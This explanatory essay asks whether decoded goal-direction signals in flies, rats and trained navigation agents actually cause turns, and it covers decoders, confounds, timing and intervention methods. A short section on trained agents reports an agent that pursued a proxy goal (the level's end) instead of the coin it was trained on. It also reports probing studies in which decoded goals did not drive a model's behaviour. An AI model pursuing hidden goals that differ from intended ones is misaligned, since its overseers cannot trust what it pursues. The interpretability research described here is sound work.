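# Whether decoded goal-direction signals drive an agent's turns

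## What does it mean for a goal signal to be upstream of a turn?

Animals and artificial agents that navigate often have internal activity that varies with the direction of their goal, such as the firing of particular brain cells in a fly or the values of internal units in a neural network. Researchers read the goal direction from this activity with a decoder, or probe, a model fitted to recover a known quantity from recordings. The decoded direction often predicts which way the agent will turn next. This may be because the activity helps produce the turn, or because it only accompanies it.

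A goal signal is upstream of a turn when it helps cause the turn, so that changing the signal changes the turn. The fullest evidence on whether goal signals are upstream of turns comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose steering circuit researchers have traced almost cell by cell. The same question arises for neural networks trained to reach targets in simulated worlds.

### The steering loop

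An agent steers toward a goal in a loop. It senses its heading (the direction it faces), compares it with its goal direction (the direction it is trying to go), turns, and senses again. Both directions are angles measured relative to the world. The goal bearing is the goal direction minus the heading, wrapped to between -180° and 180°. If angles increase anticlockwise, a positive goal bearing means the goal is to the left. The heading command is the output that makes the agent turn, such as an action choice or the activity of a steering neuron, and a positive command means a left turn.

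Suppose the goal direction is 90° and the heading is 60°. The goal bearing is +30°, so the agent should turn left. If it turns by half the goal bearing at each step, its heading goes to 75° and then 82.5°, and the bearing shrinks to 15° and then 7.5°. Wrapping matters when the angles straddle 180°. For a heading of 170° and a goal direction of -170°, plain subtraction gives -340°, nearly a full circle to the right, while the wrapped value is +20°, a short turn to the left.

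In control engineering, the setpoint is the value a system tries to hold, here the goal direction. The control error is the difference between the setpoint and the current state, which the system uses to produce action that shrinks that difference. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) describes fly steering in these terms, as a servomechanism that keeps a device pointed at a target. The paper defines error as heading minus goal, the reverse of the subtraction for the goal bearing, but its angles increase clockwise, so the two quantities have the same sign.

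Experimenters cannot see an animal's goal direction from outside, so they infer it from what the animal corrects. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) kept flies walking in virtual reality for up to weeks, and many held one direction throughout. They count that direction as a goal because the flies repeatedly undid rotations the experimenters imposed. Such a rotation is a disturbance, meaning a change to the heading or the scene that the agent did not cause.

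A goal signal is upstream of a turn, in the useful sense, if the signal at one moment affects the next turn command by a path inside the agent, with the heading and the scene held fixed. These conditions matter in a closed loop, where an agent's turns change what it senses next. Each turn alters the next goal bearing, which alters the next turn, so without the conditions, goal signals and turns would each count as upstream of the other.

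### The loop in a fly and in a network

In the fly, four kinds of cell link the compass to the legs. EPG cells are the compass. They have a bump of activity whose position follows the fly's heading. FC2 cells have their own bump, in a structure called the fan-shaped body. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found, in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, that the position of this bump follows the goal direction. Both populations connect to the 24 PFL3 cells, which compare heading with goal. Half of the PFL3 cells contact steering neurons on the left side of the brain, and half contact steering neurons on the right. One of these steering neurons, DNa02, has a copy on each side and carries steering commands to the nerve cord that controls the legs. DNa02 is only two synapses from the compass by the direct route, but about 80% of the heading input to PFL3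 cells goes through intermediate cells called Δ7.

The comparison itself needs only a little trigonometry. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the firing rate of one PFL3 cell as

$$f\big(\cos(H - H_{\text{pref}}) + d\,\cos(G - G_{\text{pref}})\big),$$

where $H$ is the heading, $G$ the goal direction, $H_{\text{pref}}$ and $G_{\text{pref}}$ the values that excite this cell most, and $d$ the relative strength of the goal input. The function $f$ is a curve taken from recordings of real cells, and its bend is essential. If $f$ were a straight line, the cosines would cancel in a sum over cells that evenly cover the circle, and the total would be the same for every heading and goal. Put squaring in place of $f$, as a simple stand-in, and the square leaves a product of the two cosines. Summed over the cells on one side, that product varies as the cosine of the goal bearing, shifted by the fixed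 offset between $H_{\text{pref}}$ and $G_{\text{pref}}$.

The offset is roughly 70° in opposite directions on the two sides, so the left total peaks when the goal lies about 70° to the left, and the right total when it lies about 70° to the right. At a goal bearing of +30°, the varying part is cos(-40°), or 0.77, on the left and cos(100°), or -0.17, on the right. The left total is larger, so the fly turns left. When the fly faces its goal, the two totals are equal.

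Two details of the circuit affect what "upstream" can mean. FC2 cells may pass the goal on without storing it, since the memory could be stored in the strength of the synapses onto them. PFL2 cells, a sister type of PFL3, share nearly all of PFL3's inputs but project to both sides of the brain. According to Westeinde and colleagues, PFL2 cells speed up turning when the fly faces far from its goal, without choosing left or right.

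The scheme doesn't depend on the fly's particular wiring either. Mitchell and Webb (2026), in *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, reduce it to compass neurons, goal neurons and steering neurons. Each goal neuron selects left and right steering neurons, and the animal turns until their activity balances. They simulated a deliberately irregular circuit with four compass, five steering and three goal neurons, and it still steered. The goal can vary too. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, found that when a fly tracking an odour plume leaves it, FC2 cells signal the direction back to the plume's edge.

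A recurrent network policy has equivalent parts, though nobody labels them. Such a network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step, and a policy turns that state into an action. The agent in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) has to find the place shown in a picture, and at each step it computes

$$\tilde g_t = \phi(o_t, g), \qquad h_t = h(h_{t-1}, \tilde g_t, \zeta(a_{t-1})), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(h_t).$$

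Here $o_t$ is the current view, $g$ the picture of the goal, $h_t$ the hidden state, and $a_t$ the action (move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop). The functions $\phi$ and $\zeta$ encode the images and the previous action. The heading command is the choice of a left or right turn. If the agent has a setpoint or a control error, it is somewhere in $h_t$, and we can find it only by experiment.

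Other designs supply more of the parts directly as inputs. In *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (2026), the agent receives a fixed goal vector at the start of each episode, which is roughly a setpoint, and signals that track its own position, which are roughly a current state. The walking robot in *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) receives the relative location of its goal and its own previous action. Its network therefore contains a goal signal and a record of the last command by construction, whether or not it uses them.

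### Four causal arrangements

At least four causal arrangements would let a decoder read a goal direction from a group of cells or units and predict the agent's turns from it. They differ in what happens when an experimenter changes the signal without changing anything the agent senses.

In the simplest case, the goal signal drives the turn command. If experimenters shift the signal to represent a goal 40° further left, the command should also shift left, and an agent free to move should settle on a course 40° to the left of its old one. Flies do something close to this when experimenters move the FC2 bump with a laser.

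A common cause may instead drive both the signal and the command. *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* points out that when cues are continuously available, an animal can reach food through a chain of reflexes with no explicit goal signal. A smell on the left could turn the fly left directly and separately excite cells that play no part in steering. A decoder would find "goal to the left" in those cells. Changing their activity would not affect the turn, but moving the smell would change both the activity and the turn. This is a practical concern, because *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* cites work in rodents and primates where the strength of a brain area's correlation with choices did not match the effect of inactivating that area.

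A motor command can also cause the signal. Brains relay copies of their motor commands to other areas, and *Organization of an Ascending Circuit that Conveys Flight Motor State* distinguishes efference copies, which go to early stages of processing, from corollary discharge, which goes to higher ones. In steering, either can serve as a command copy, an internal signal that reflects a turn already chosen and does not help to choose it. Changing the copy does not affect that turn, even though changing the command changes the copy. A command copy can appear before the movement starts. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the example of somatosensory cortex, the brain's area for touch and body sense, which could receive movement information from motor cortex before the movement without helping to generate it.

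A copy of one turn can still affect the next. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed the efference copy in 1950 to explain why a fly's reflex to follow a moving scene isn't triggered when the fly's own turn moves the scene. In their account, the copy cancels the expected motion. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, they then rotated a fly's head by 180°, which reversed the visual motion, and the fly circled continuously once it had begun to move. The robot policy that receives its own previous action can be affected in the same way. So a claim that a signal is upstream, or that it is only a copy, must specify which turn it refers to.

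Finally, the signal may be one of several parallel routes to the turn. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) shows that DNa02 responds to simulated odour and heat as well as to the compass system, and that a second steering cell, DNa01, has largely separate inputs. *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila* (Yang, Brezovec and colleagues, 2024) reports two cell types, downstream of distinct brain networks, that turn the fly by different leg movements: one lengthens the strides on the outside of the turn and the other weakens those on the inside. If the routes are parallel, changing one signal should shift the turn only part of the way. Removing it may have no visible effect if the other routes compensate, and rotation speed did stay the same when Rayshubskiy and colleagues silenced either DNa01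 or DNa02.

An intervention on the signal is therefore more informative if the turn changes than if it doesn't. If changing only the signal changes the turn, the signal is upstream. If the turn stays the same, the signal may share a cause with the command, be a copy of it, or drive it alongside other routes that compensate for the change.

### Upstream and control error are separate claims

A signal known to be upstream of a turn could still represent a setpoint, a control error or a planned turn. All three lie on the path to the command, and changing any of them changes the turn. They can differ in how they respond to a disturbance. Suppose an agent has a heading of 60° and a goal direction of 90°, and turns 10° at a time. A gust swings it 20° to the right, to a heading of 40°. The setpoint stays at 90°, the control error grows from +30° to +50°, and the planned turn is still 10° to the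 left.

In the fly, the FC2 bump behaves like a setpoint, and the left-right difference in PFL3 activity behaves like an error. DNa02 activity is closer to the turn command. When Rayshubskiy and colleagues simulated an attractive odour or aversive heat on one side of the fly, DNa02 activity matched the side of the turn rather than the side of the stimulus. Planned turns are also easy to decode from artificial networks. In a simulated drone studied in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), the next action was the most decodable quantity in the hidden state, scoring 0.91 against 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's own position, because the policy selects its action from that state. A probe for goal bearing in such a network could score well by decoding the planned turn instead.

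A signal is a control error only if it is the difference between a setpoint and the current state, the command depends on it, and the resulting turn shrinks it. A signal can therefore match the goal bearing to within a degree without being a control error. The agent in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* has an actor, which picks the action, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and both read from the same hidden state. The hidden state could encode goal bearing because it improves the critic's estimate, while the actor gives it no weight. A signal that is upstream of the turn can also fail to be a control error. A fly that turns away from heat may well use the bearing of the heat source, but its turn makes that bearing larger.

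### Why it matters for trained agents

Researchers look for goals inside trained agents partly because behaviour in training can leave it unclear what the agents pursue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The coin was still in plain view, so a probe might well have read its direction correctly from the network, but that readout would not have shown where the agent was going.

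The general problem is well known in interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers of a network may never use a property that a probe decodes from an earlier one. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a clear example in a language model that had inferred how expert its conversation partner was. The partner's expertise was most decodable at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. Changing it began to affect the output only near layer 36.

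Navigation goals can show the same gap. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid drawn in text, and their probe recovered 83 to 99% of goal squares. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity in one run with activity recorded in another. Patching single layers at the positions where the probe had decoded the goal did not change the model's moves. The moves could still depend on a goal signal spread over many layers, but the decoded signal is weak evidence about what the model pursues.

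Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) obtained better evidence in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They decoded the direction to the destination in a network that plans taxi routes through Manhattan, with a median error of 18.1°, and then removed that signal. On the longest trips, the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, while nearly all moves still followed real streets. Removing an equally large random part of the network's activity made almost no difference.

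## How is a goal direction decoded, and what can pass for one?

Beckmann and colleagues used a decoder to find the goal direction in their taxi-route network before removing it. Researchers train a decoder on examples in which they already know the goal direction. If the decoder scores well, something in the activity varies with the goal, but it may be the agent's heading or movement.

### Fitting a decoder to an angle

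Researchers record the activity at many moments, as firing rates of cells or values of hidden units, and pair each recording with the goal direction at that moment. Fitting a decoder to the angle itself works badly, because 179° and -179° are almost the same direction but numerically far apart. *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a study of transformer networks on navigation tasks, uses the standard solution. It fits the sine and cosine of the angle separately and then recovers the angle from the two:

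$$\hat s = w_s \cdot x + b_s, \qquad \hat c = w_c \cdot x + b_c, \qquad \hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\hat s, \hat c).$$

Here $x$ is the recorded activity, $\hat s$ and $\hat c$ are the estimated sine and cosine, and atan2 is the full-circle version of the arctangent. Ridge regression sets the weights $w$ and $b$ by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

The circular error is the decoded angle minus the true angle, wrapped the same way as the goal bearing. If goal directions are spread evenly, random guessing gives an average absolute error of 90°.

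The decoder needs to be tested on episodes that were not used to fit it. Neighbouring moments in an episode are nearly identical, so a decoder fitted on some of them can do well on the rest just by identifying the episode. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed networks that learn to predict how their surroundings respond to actions. They collected 1,000 episodes and used 80% of them for fitting and the other 20% for testing, without dividing any episode between the two. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) instead fits on the first 75% of each episode and tests on the last 25%. That is reasonable for decoding the agent's displacement, as the paper does, because displacement keeps changing. It would be a poor test for a goal that stays fixed throughout the episode.

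Beckmann and colleagues fitted their decoder on 6,000 taxi rides and tested it on 3,000 others. They left out positions fewer than three moves from the destination, where a single move can change the direction to the goal by a large angle.

### A bump of activity as a decoder

In flies, the position of the activity bump does the same job with almost no fitting. Mussells Pires and colleagues divided their images of the fan-shaped body into 16 columns and measured the fluorescence of the FC2 cells in each, which rises with activity. They then computed a population vector average. Each column counts as an arrow that points in the column's assigned direction $\theta_k$, with a length equal to its activity $a_k$. The direction of the summed arrows is the position of the bump:

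$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\Big(\sum_k a_k \sin\theta_k,\; \sum_k a_k \cos\theta_k\Big).$$

If four columns at 0°, 90°, 180° and -90° have activities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the bump is at 45°. This is the decoder described earlier, with its weights set by anatomy. The length of the summed arrow measures how distinct the bump is, so researchers can discard moments when the bump is too faint to read. For the EPG cells, the fly's compass, Mussells Pires and colleagues used a similar method based on a Fourier transform, because the EPG bump appears twice along the structure they imaged.

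Weisman and colleagues explain that the offset between a bump's position and the direction it represents in the world differs from fly to fly, so that direction can't be determined from anatomy. To compare the bumps with the bright bar that served as the fly's landmark, Mussells Pires and colleagues subtracted the average offset in each recording. When they used the FC2 bump as an input to their steering model, they aligned it by assuming that a fly's heading matches its goal on average. The bump therefore shows how the goal direction changes within a recording, but the goal's absolute direction is inferred from the fly's behaviour.

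### Heading can pass for a goal

An agent that steers well faces its goal most of the time, so a signal for its heading looks much like a signal for its goal. In the fly recordings, the position of the bar, which gives the fly's heading, correlated with the position of the EPG bump at r = 0.88 and with that of the FC2 bump at r = 0.61. These correlations alone don't rule out that FC2 cells are a second, noisier compass. Both bumps also stayed fairly still while a fly walked straight. They separated only when the experimenters suddenly rotated the scene. The EPG bump then followed the new heading, while the FC2 bump stayed, on average, where it was.

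A small decoding error doesn't rule out this confound. If an agent's headings scatter around its goal direction with a standard deviation of 15°, a decoder that outputs the heading has a median error of about 10°. That is lower than the 18.1° in the taxi network, even though the decoder uses no goal signal. Goal bearing is even easier to decode accurately without a goal signal. In the same agent, a decoder that ignores the activity and always outputs "straight ahead" also has a median error of about 10°.

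Movement can also contribute, because FC2 activity rises with walking speed and varies with turning speed and with how steadily the fly holds its heading. The population vector's direction is mostly unaffected, since scaling all the columns equally doesn't change it. But a decoder with freely fitted weights could use the differences in activity strength.

### Controls for heading and movement

One good control is a baseline decoder that receives only the agent's heading, position and recent actions, with no neural activity. Researchers fit it on the same episodes as the main decoder, then fit another that also receives the activity. If adding the activity does not reduce the error on held-out episodes, there is no evidence that it carries goal information beyond what is already in the behaviour. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* compares its decoders with a simpler baseline based on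 average displacement. For a goal direction, a baseline without heading would be too easy to beat.

Researchers can also analyze the baseline's residuals. They predict the sine and cosine of the goal direction from heading, position and recent actions, predict each unit's activity from the same variables, and test whether the two sets of residuals are related. This test is informative mainly when detours, obstacles or disturbances take the agent off course. If the agent never leaves its course, its heading already predicts the goal direction, so there is almost no residual to test. The test can also be too strict, because recent actions are partly effects of the goal, and including them may remove some of a genuine goal signal.

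Shuffling the labels gives a chance level for decoding. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report each probe's error as a percentage of its error with shuffled targets. In recordings where activity and behaviour both drift slowly, shuffling the labels moment by moment destroys the drift and makes chance performance look worse than it is. Shifting all the labels together by a random amount of time preserves the drift. Neither control rules out the heading confound, because a pure heading signal also gives above-chance decoding of the goal.

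A harder test is to fit the decoder on some goal directions and test it on others. If an experiment has only a few goals, a decoder can learn a separate pattern for each, such as the view along the usual route, without learning anything about direction in general, and testing it on new goals reveals this. The test is difficult in flies because each fly typically adopts only a few goal directions in an experiment.

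The choice of decoder also affects the conclusion, because a linear decoder can miss information that is present. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this in a simulation of a cart that swings up a pole, scrambling the true state with a reversible nonlinear function. Linear decoding was poor even without noise, while nonlinear decoding remained perfect.

*LCLA* (2026) reports a similar gap in a navigating agent that learns to predict the internal state of a teacher network with privileged information. Linear probes read the goal bearing from the teacher's state with a mean error of 0.03°, but recovered almost nothing about the goal's position from the agent's predicted state. Yet the same action network produced matching steering directions from the two states 84.3% of the time. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no steering signal.

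Nonlinear decoders have the opposite problem, because they can compute a quantity that the agent never computes. Imagine that some cells encode only the heading $H$ and others only the goal direction $G$. The sine of the goal bearing is

$$\sin(G - H) = \sin G \cos H - \cos G \sin H.$$

A nonlinear decoder can do these multiplications itself, so it can produce an accurate goal bearing even if no cell compares heading with goal. A linear decoder cannot do them, so when heading and goal direction vary independently, it can decode the bearing only where the cells have already combined the two. Success with a linear decoder is therefore stronger evidence that a circuit contains a control error.

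Any decoder's errors carry over into later analyses, including estimates of how much of the goal's effect on turning passes through the goal-direction signal.

### When the goal label comes from behaviour

Training a decoder also requires correct goal directions, but a fly cannot report its goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues therefore took the goal to be the fly's mean heading during a straight stretch of walking. They counted a stretch as straight if the fly covered more than 200 mm, about 70 body lengths, without straying more than 25 mm from a straight line.

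Using this label to explain turns within the same stretch is partly circular. For example, if a stretch has only two moments and the fly's heading is 0° and then 20°, the mean heading is 10°. At the first moment the "goal" is therefore 10° to the left, and the fly turns left. Any two different headings would show a turn toward their mean, whatever caused the turn. The effect is weaker in longer stretches but doesn't disappear, because headings to the left of the mean have to balance headings to the right. Selecting straight stretches strengthens the effect, since a fly that wandered off and didn't return would have ended the stretch.

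Taking the goal label from other data reduces the problem. In their rotation trials, Mussells Pires and colleagues used the fly's heading before the rotation as its goal. Weisman and colleagues found that flies kept a consistent goal direction after twelve hours without a visual cue, so a researcher could infer a fly's goal on one day and use it to explain turns on the next.

An experimenter who sets the goal avoids the circularity, because they know the correct direction without consulting the headings they want to explain. Mussells Pires and colleagues did this with wind. They blew air at flies for 30 seconds from one of six directions relative to the bar, and the flies turned to walk into it. They then switched off the air and moved the bar by 180°, which left the flies facing the opposite way relative to the bar. The flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from.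 However, the experimenters didn't record neural activity during this task, so it doesn't test the FC2 decoder.

The odour experiments of Siliciano and colleagues come closer to such a test. Their flies walked in darkness along the edge of a virtual odour plume whose position the experimenters set. In behavioural tests, they tilted the plume by 45° or 90° relative to the wind, and the flies adjusted the direction of their returns. When the plume vanished while a fly was outside it, the fly kept heading in the direction it had taken on earlier returns, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres. Researchers can therefore compare the direction that FC2 cells signal with the layout of the plume, without averaging the fly's heading.

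An agent may still not adopt the goal an experimenter sets. In the wind task, some flies followed all six directions and others followed fewer. The agent trained to collect a coin ran to the end of the level instead. An assigned goal is a reliable label only if the experimenter has checked that the agent pursues it.

### Distance to a goal in the rat

A recent study of rats shows how difficult it is to remove covarying signals, even with several controls. In *Distance Mapping and Variable-Specific Geometry of Goal-Relevant Frames in the Retrosplenial Cortex*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded from the retrosplenial cortex, which rats need for normal navigation. They studied the distance to a goal, not its direction, but the difficulty is the same. Five rats had to find an unmarked zone in a circular arena one metre across and wait there for two seconds to earn a food pellet. Of 463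 neurons, 62 appeared to encode the distance to the zone. But the rats slowed down as they approached it, so a neuron that encoded speed could seem to encode distance.

Chen and colleagues checked whether other variables could explain the neurons' apparent tuning to goal distance. They fitted each neuron's firing with a regression, including head direction, speed, distance to the goal, position or the bearing of the nearest wall only if it improved predictions on held-out data. They compared each neuron's distance tuning with 1,000 time-shifted versions of its activity, and excluded moments when the rat was waiting or moving slower than 5 cm per second. They also simulated neurons tuned only to head direction, walls or speed, using the rats' real paths as input. The real population encoded distances to points in the goal's half of the arena better than distances to points in the other half,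 but the simulated population did not. In darkness, with the visual cue removed, 27 of the 62 neurons kept their distance tuning.

eLife published the study with its reviews in August 2026, and the editors judged the main claims about distance coding "incompletely supported". One reviewer suspected that many of the distance neurons really encode speed, and predicted that their tuning would reverse if rats had to run through the goal instead of stopping there. The same reviewer objected that the regression adds variables one at a time, so after one of two correlated variables is included, the other may improve the fit too little to qualify, even if the neuron encodes it. Many of the neurons also fired most either at the goal, which could reflect slowing down, or at the arena's edge, which could reflect the wall. The reviewer asked how many neurons would count as tuned to a random place other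 than the goal, and whether the tuning moved with the goal.

The other reviewer also found the evidence for distance coding weak. That opinion deserves less weight because the reviewer described the study as using mice and calcium imaging, when it used rats and electrodes. The published version is unrevised and includes no author reply.

The first reviewer's objections are strong. The regression and the simulations can remove only the effects of the movements they include, and neither includes acceleration or turning speed. The goal also stayed in one place throughout each session, so the rat's distance to it depended entirely on the rat's position. Chen and colleagues moved the goal between sessions, but say that single neurons are hard to follow reliably over such long recordings. Evidence that the same neurons shift their tuning when the goal moves would be much more convincing.

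Other experiments separate these variables by design. In *Active pursuit gates egocentric coding in Retrosplenial Cortex*, Saldanha, Bjerke and colleagues (2026) recorded from the same region while rats chased a moving bait, so the rat's position no longer determined its distance from the goal. *A multiplexed striatal architecture for generalized spatial goal progress* describes recordings from the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, as rats navigated to changing goals. A decoder for the distance to the goal, as a fraction of the whole journey, also worked on journeys outside its training data. Its output tracked the distance left along the path rather than the time left, although the two usually shrink together.

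## Does the signal come before the turn?

A signal that helps cause a turn has to change before the turn does, so a decoded goal signal that really follows the turn can't have caused it. Timing is easy to test because it requires recordings but no intervention. A signal that changes before the turn may have helped cause it, but signals with no effect on turning can also change first.

### Averages aligned to an event

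The simplest way to measure the signal's lead over the turn is an event-aligned average. Researchers choose a kind of event, such as a sharp rise in the signal or the start of a turn. They take the stretch of recording around each event, align the stretches on the event and average them. Noise unrelated to the event averages away, and the lead is the time from the signal's peak to the turn's peak.

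Mussells Pires and colleagues measured how far activity in the PFL3 cells, which compare heading with goal, precedes a turn. In ten flies, they imaged the cells' endings on both sides of the brain using a calcium indicator, a protein that brightens when a cell is active. They then averaged the flies' turning speed around moments when the difference between right and left rose or fell sharply. The difference peaked about 100 ms before the turning speed, and the flies turned toward the more active side. The difference also trailed the flies' heading error by about 200 ms. This order of heading error, PFL3 difference and turn is what one would expect if the fly steers by a control error.

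However, a signal that tracks the goal bearing could peak before turning speed does even if it had no influence on turning. As long as the goal stays fixed, the speed of a corrective turn is the rate at which the goal bearing shrinks. When a fly drifts off course and comes back, the bearing peaks when the fly stops drifting and its turning speed is zero. The corrective turn is fastest later, when the bearing is shrinking fastest, so the bearing peaks before turning speed does, whatever the mechanism.

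Suppose a fly weaves around its course with a period of 1.2 seconds, so that its goal bearing varies as $\cos(2\pi t/1.2)$ and its turning speed as $\sin(2\pi t/1.2)$. The turning speed then peaks a quarter of a cycle (300 ms) after the bearing. A cell that followed the bearing with a 200 ms delay would peak 100 ms before the turn, even if it had no connection to the legs. The PFL3 recordings have the same latencies. PFL3 cells do connect directly to steering neurons, so they are unlikely to be passive, but the latencies alone don't show that they drive the turn.

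Rayshubskiy and colleagues controlled when the sequence started by using light to activate the smell receptors on one antenna for half a second. Meanwhile, they recorded with an electrode from DNa02, the steering neuron that carries commands toward the legs. On average over four flies, DNa02 became active about 150 ms before the turn, so the turn can't have set off this activity. But the simulated odour could also have reached the legs by other routes, so it may have caused the activity and the turn separately.

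An average aligned to turns also leaves out every occasion when the signal appeared and no turn followed. Rayshubskiy and colleagues found such occasions in DNa02. The simulated odour changed the cell's firing about as much in a standing fly as in a walking one, but the standing fly didn't measurably turn. They could not rule out changes in posture too small to detect.

DNa02 firing also rises about 250 ms before a standing fly starts to move, so part of a single cell's lead over the turn may come from the start of walking rather than from direction. Subtracting the left cell's activity from the right cell's removes whatever the two share.

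### Lagged correlations and linear filters

A lagged cross-correlation uses a whole stretch of recording instead of selected events. If $s_t$ is the signal and $u_t$ the turning speed at time $t$, it is

$$C(\tau) = \operatorname{corr}(s_t,\, u_{t+\tau}).$$

Researchers compute the correlation between the signal and turning at a range of lags $\tau$ and look for the peak. A peak at a positive lag means the signal comes before the turn.

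Westeinde and colleagues used this measure on electrode recordings from single PFL2 and PFL3 cells, while the virtual scene jumped by 90° or 180° every minute. They analyzed the jumps that the fly corrected within four seconds, correlating the size of the cell's voltage change with the fly's rotation speed at lags of up to one second in either direction. The voltage changed before the fly turned. They recorded voltage with an electrode, which responds almost instantly, so the delay of a slow indicator can't have distorted this result.

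Westeinde and colleagues also averaged the voltage and rotation speed around corrected jumps. They gave the fly ten seconds to correct instead of four, but required it to return closer to its original heading. The average included only 157 of 701 jumps of 90° and 91 of 624 jumps of 180°. Each jump came before both the voltage change and the turn, so it could have caused each separately.

Cross-correlations tend to have broad peaks because most neural signals change slowly. Suppose a signal alone determines the turn, exactly one step later, and the signal's autocorrelation, its correlation with its own earlier values, falls by a fifth with each step. The cross-correlation is then 1 at a lag of one step, 0.8 at lags of zero and two, and 0.64 at lags of minus one and three. The signal appears to predict turns several steps ahead, and even to follow them, although it only affects the turn one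 step later.

A linear filter removes this spread. It models the turn as a weighted sum of signal values at different lags,

$$u_t = \sum_k h_k\, s_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $h_k$ is the weight of the signal $k$ steps earlier and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the signal doesn't explain. Researchers find the weights by dividing the cross-correlation by the signal's autocorrelation, one frequency at a time. In the example, this gives a weight of 1 at one step and 0 everywhere else. The weights describe the average turn that follows a brief pulse in the signal.

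Rayshubskiy and colleagues computed such filters for 13 recordings of DNa02 and 10 of DNa01, the second steering cell. A rise in either cell's firing typically preceded a turn toward that cell's side, with an average lag of about 150 ms. The DNa02 filter was larger and had two phases of opposite sign, so a sustained rise in firing predicts only a brief turn. The DNa01 filter had a single phase, so a sustained rise predicts a sustained turn.

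In simultaneous recordings of DNa01 and DNa02 from four flies, DNa02's firing usually changed first. The researchers link this order to the cells' largely separate inputs, which would let one steering cell change its firing before the other without driving it.

A filter corrects for the signal's autocorrelation but not for other inputs that affect the turn. In a closed loop, it also mixes the signal's effect on turns with the turns' effect on the signal.

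### A lead of several seconds

The longest lead in the fly comes from the FC2 cells, whose bump of activity follows the goal direction. Siliciano and colleagues imaged FC2 and EPG cells together in six flies that were tracking a virtual odour plume 10 mm wide. After a fly had entered the plume 20 times, the researchers shifted the plume 3 mm further away on every third return, so the fly had to search longer.

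The FC2 bump followed the fly's heading while the fly was inside the plume and just after it left. The bump then moved to point toward the plume's edge, several seconds before the fly turned that way. The EPG bump kept following the heading. Siliciano and colleagues found no sign that FC2 cells signal the direction in which flies leave the plume, so the evidence that the signal comes before the turn covers only turns back toward the plume.

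Measurement errors are unlikely to explain such a long lead. Both populations carried the same indicator, so an indicator delay would affect both bumps about equally. The microscope took 3 to 10 images per second, and the researchers interpolated between images to get values every 100 ms. Interpolation can make a change seem early, but by no more than the gap between images, which was at most a third of a second. The researchers also used the same correction to turn bump positions into directions for both populations, so it can't have created a difference between them.

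A common cause is harder to rule out. Losing the odour could move the FC2 bump soon afterwards and separately trigger a turn several seconds later. A longer lead leaves more time for other events to affect when the fly turns. But silencing the FC2 cells impaired plume tracking, which suggests that they contribute to it. Siliciano and colleagues also note that the delay is similar to the time flies take to correct their course after experimenters use light to impose a goal on these cells.

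Because the recordings are aligned to returns, they also don't show how often the bump pointed to the edge without the fly turning back.

### What lengthens or shortens a measured lead

PFL3 activity leads the turn by 100 ms and DNa02 activity by 150 ms, so taken at face value, DNa02 becomes active first. But PFL3 cells connect directly to DNa02, so the steering signal should pass from PFL3 to DNa02. The turns differed between the two experiments, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from differences in how activity and turning were measured.

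Calcium indicators shorten the measured lead because they brighten after the cell becomes active. In flies, the imaged EPG signal follows a change in heading by about 200 ms, and Westeinde and colleagues found the same delay in the position of the PFL2 bump. Part of this delay comes from the circuit and part from the indicator. If the indicator delayed the PFL3 signal by 100 ms, the true lead would be 200 ms, which is 100 ms longer than measured. A slow enough indicator can reverse the measured order. For example, if a signal that drives the turn leads it by 50 ms and the indicator adds a delay of 150 ms, the signal appears 100 ms after the turn.

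Treadmills, by contrast, lengthen the measured lead. A tethered fly turns by pushing a floating ball, and the ball's inertia delays the measured turn. Rayshubskiy and colleagues say that their 150 ms lead may partly reflect this inertia. A slow camera also lengthens the lead. Mussells Pires and colleagues measured a 30 ms delay in their ball tracking and shifted the data to correct for it.

Smoothing can make the signal's lead over the turn look longer or shorter than it is. A filter that averages equally over past and future values leaves a symmetrical peak in place but makes its onset look earlier. If the lead is measured between onsets, smoothing the signal this way lengthens it, and smoothing the turn shortens it. A filter that uses only past values delays whatever it is applied to, so smoothing the signal shortens the lead and smoothing the turn lengthens it.

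These effects are large enough to matter for PFL3. Mussells Pires and colleagues smoothed the left-right difference with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 200 ms before looking for peaks, and averaged turning speed over 500 ms. Both are longer than the 100 ms lead. Comparing peaks instead of onsets reduces the problem, but doesn't remove it if the peaks are lopsided. The researchers also took about 109 ms to image both sides of the brain once, which is about as long as the lead. Averaging over many events can resolve differences shorter than the imaging time, but the 100 ms figure is still approximate.

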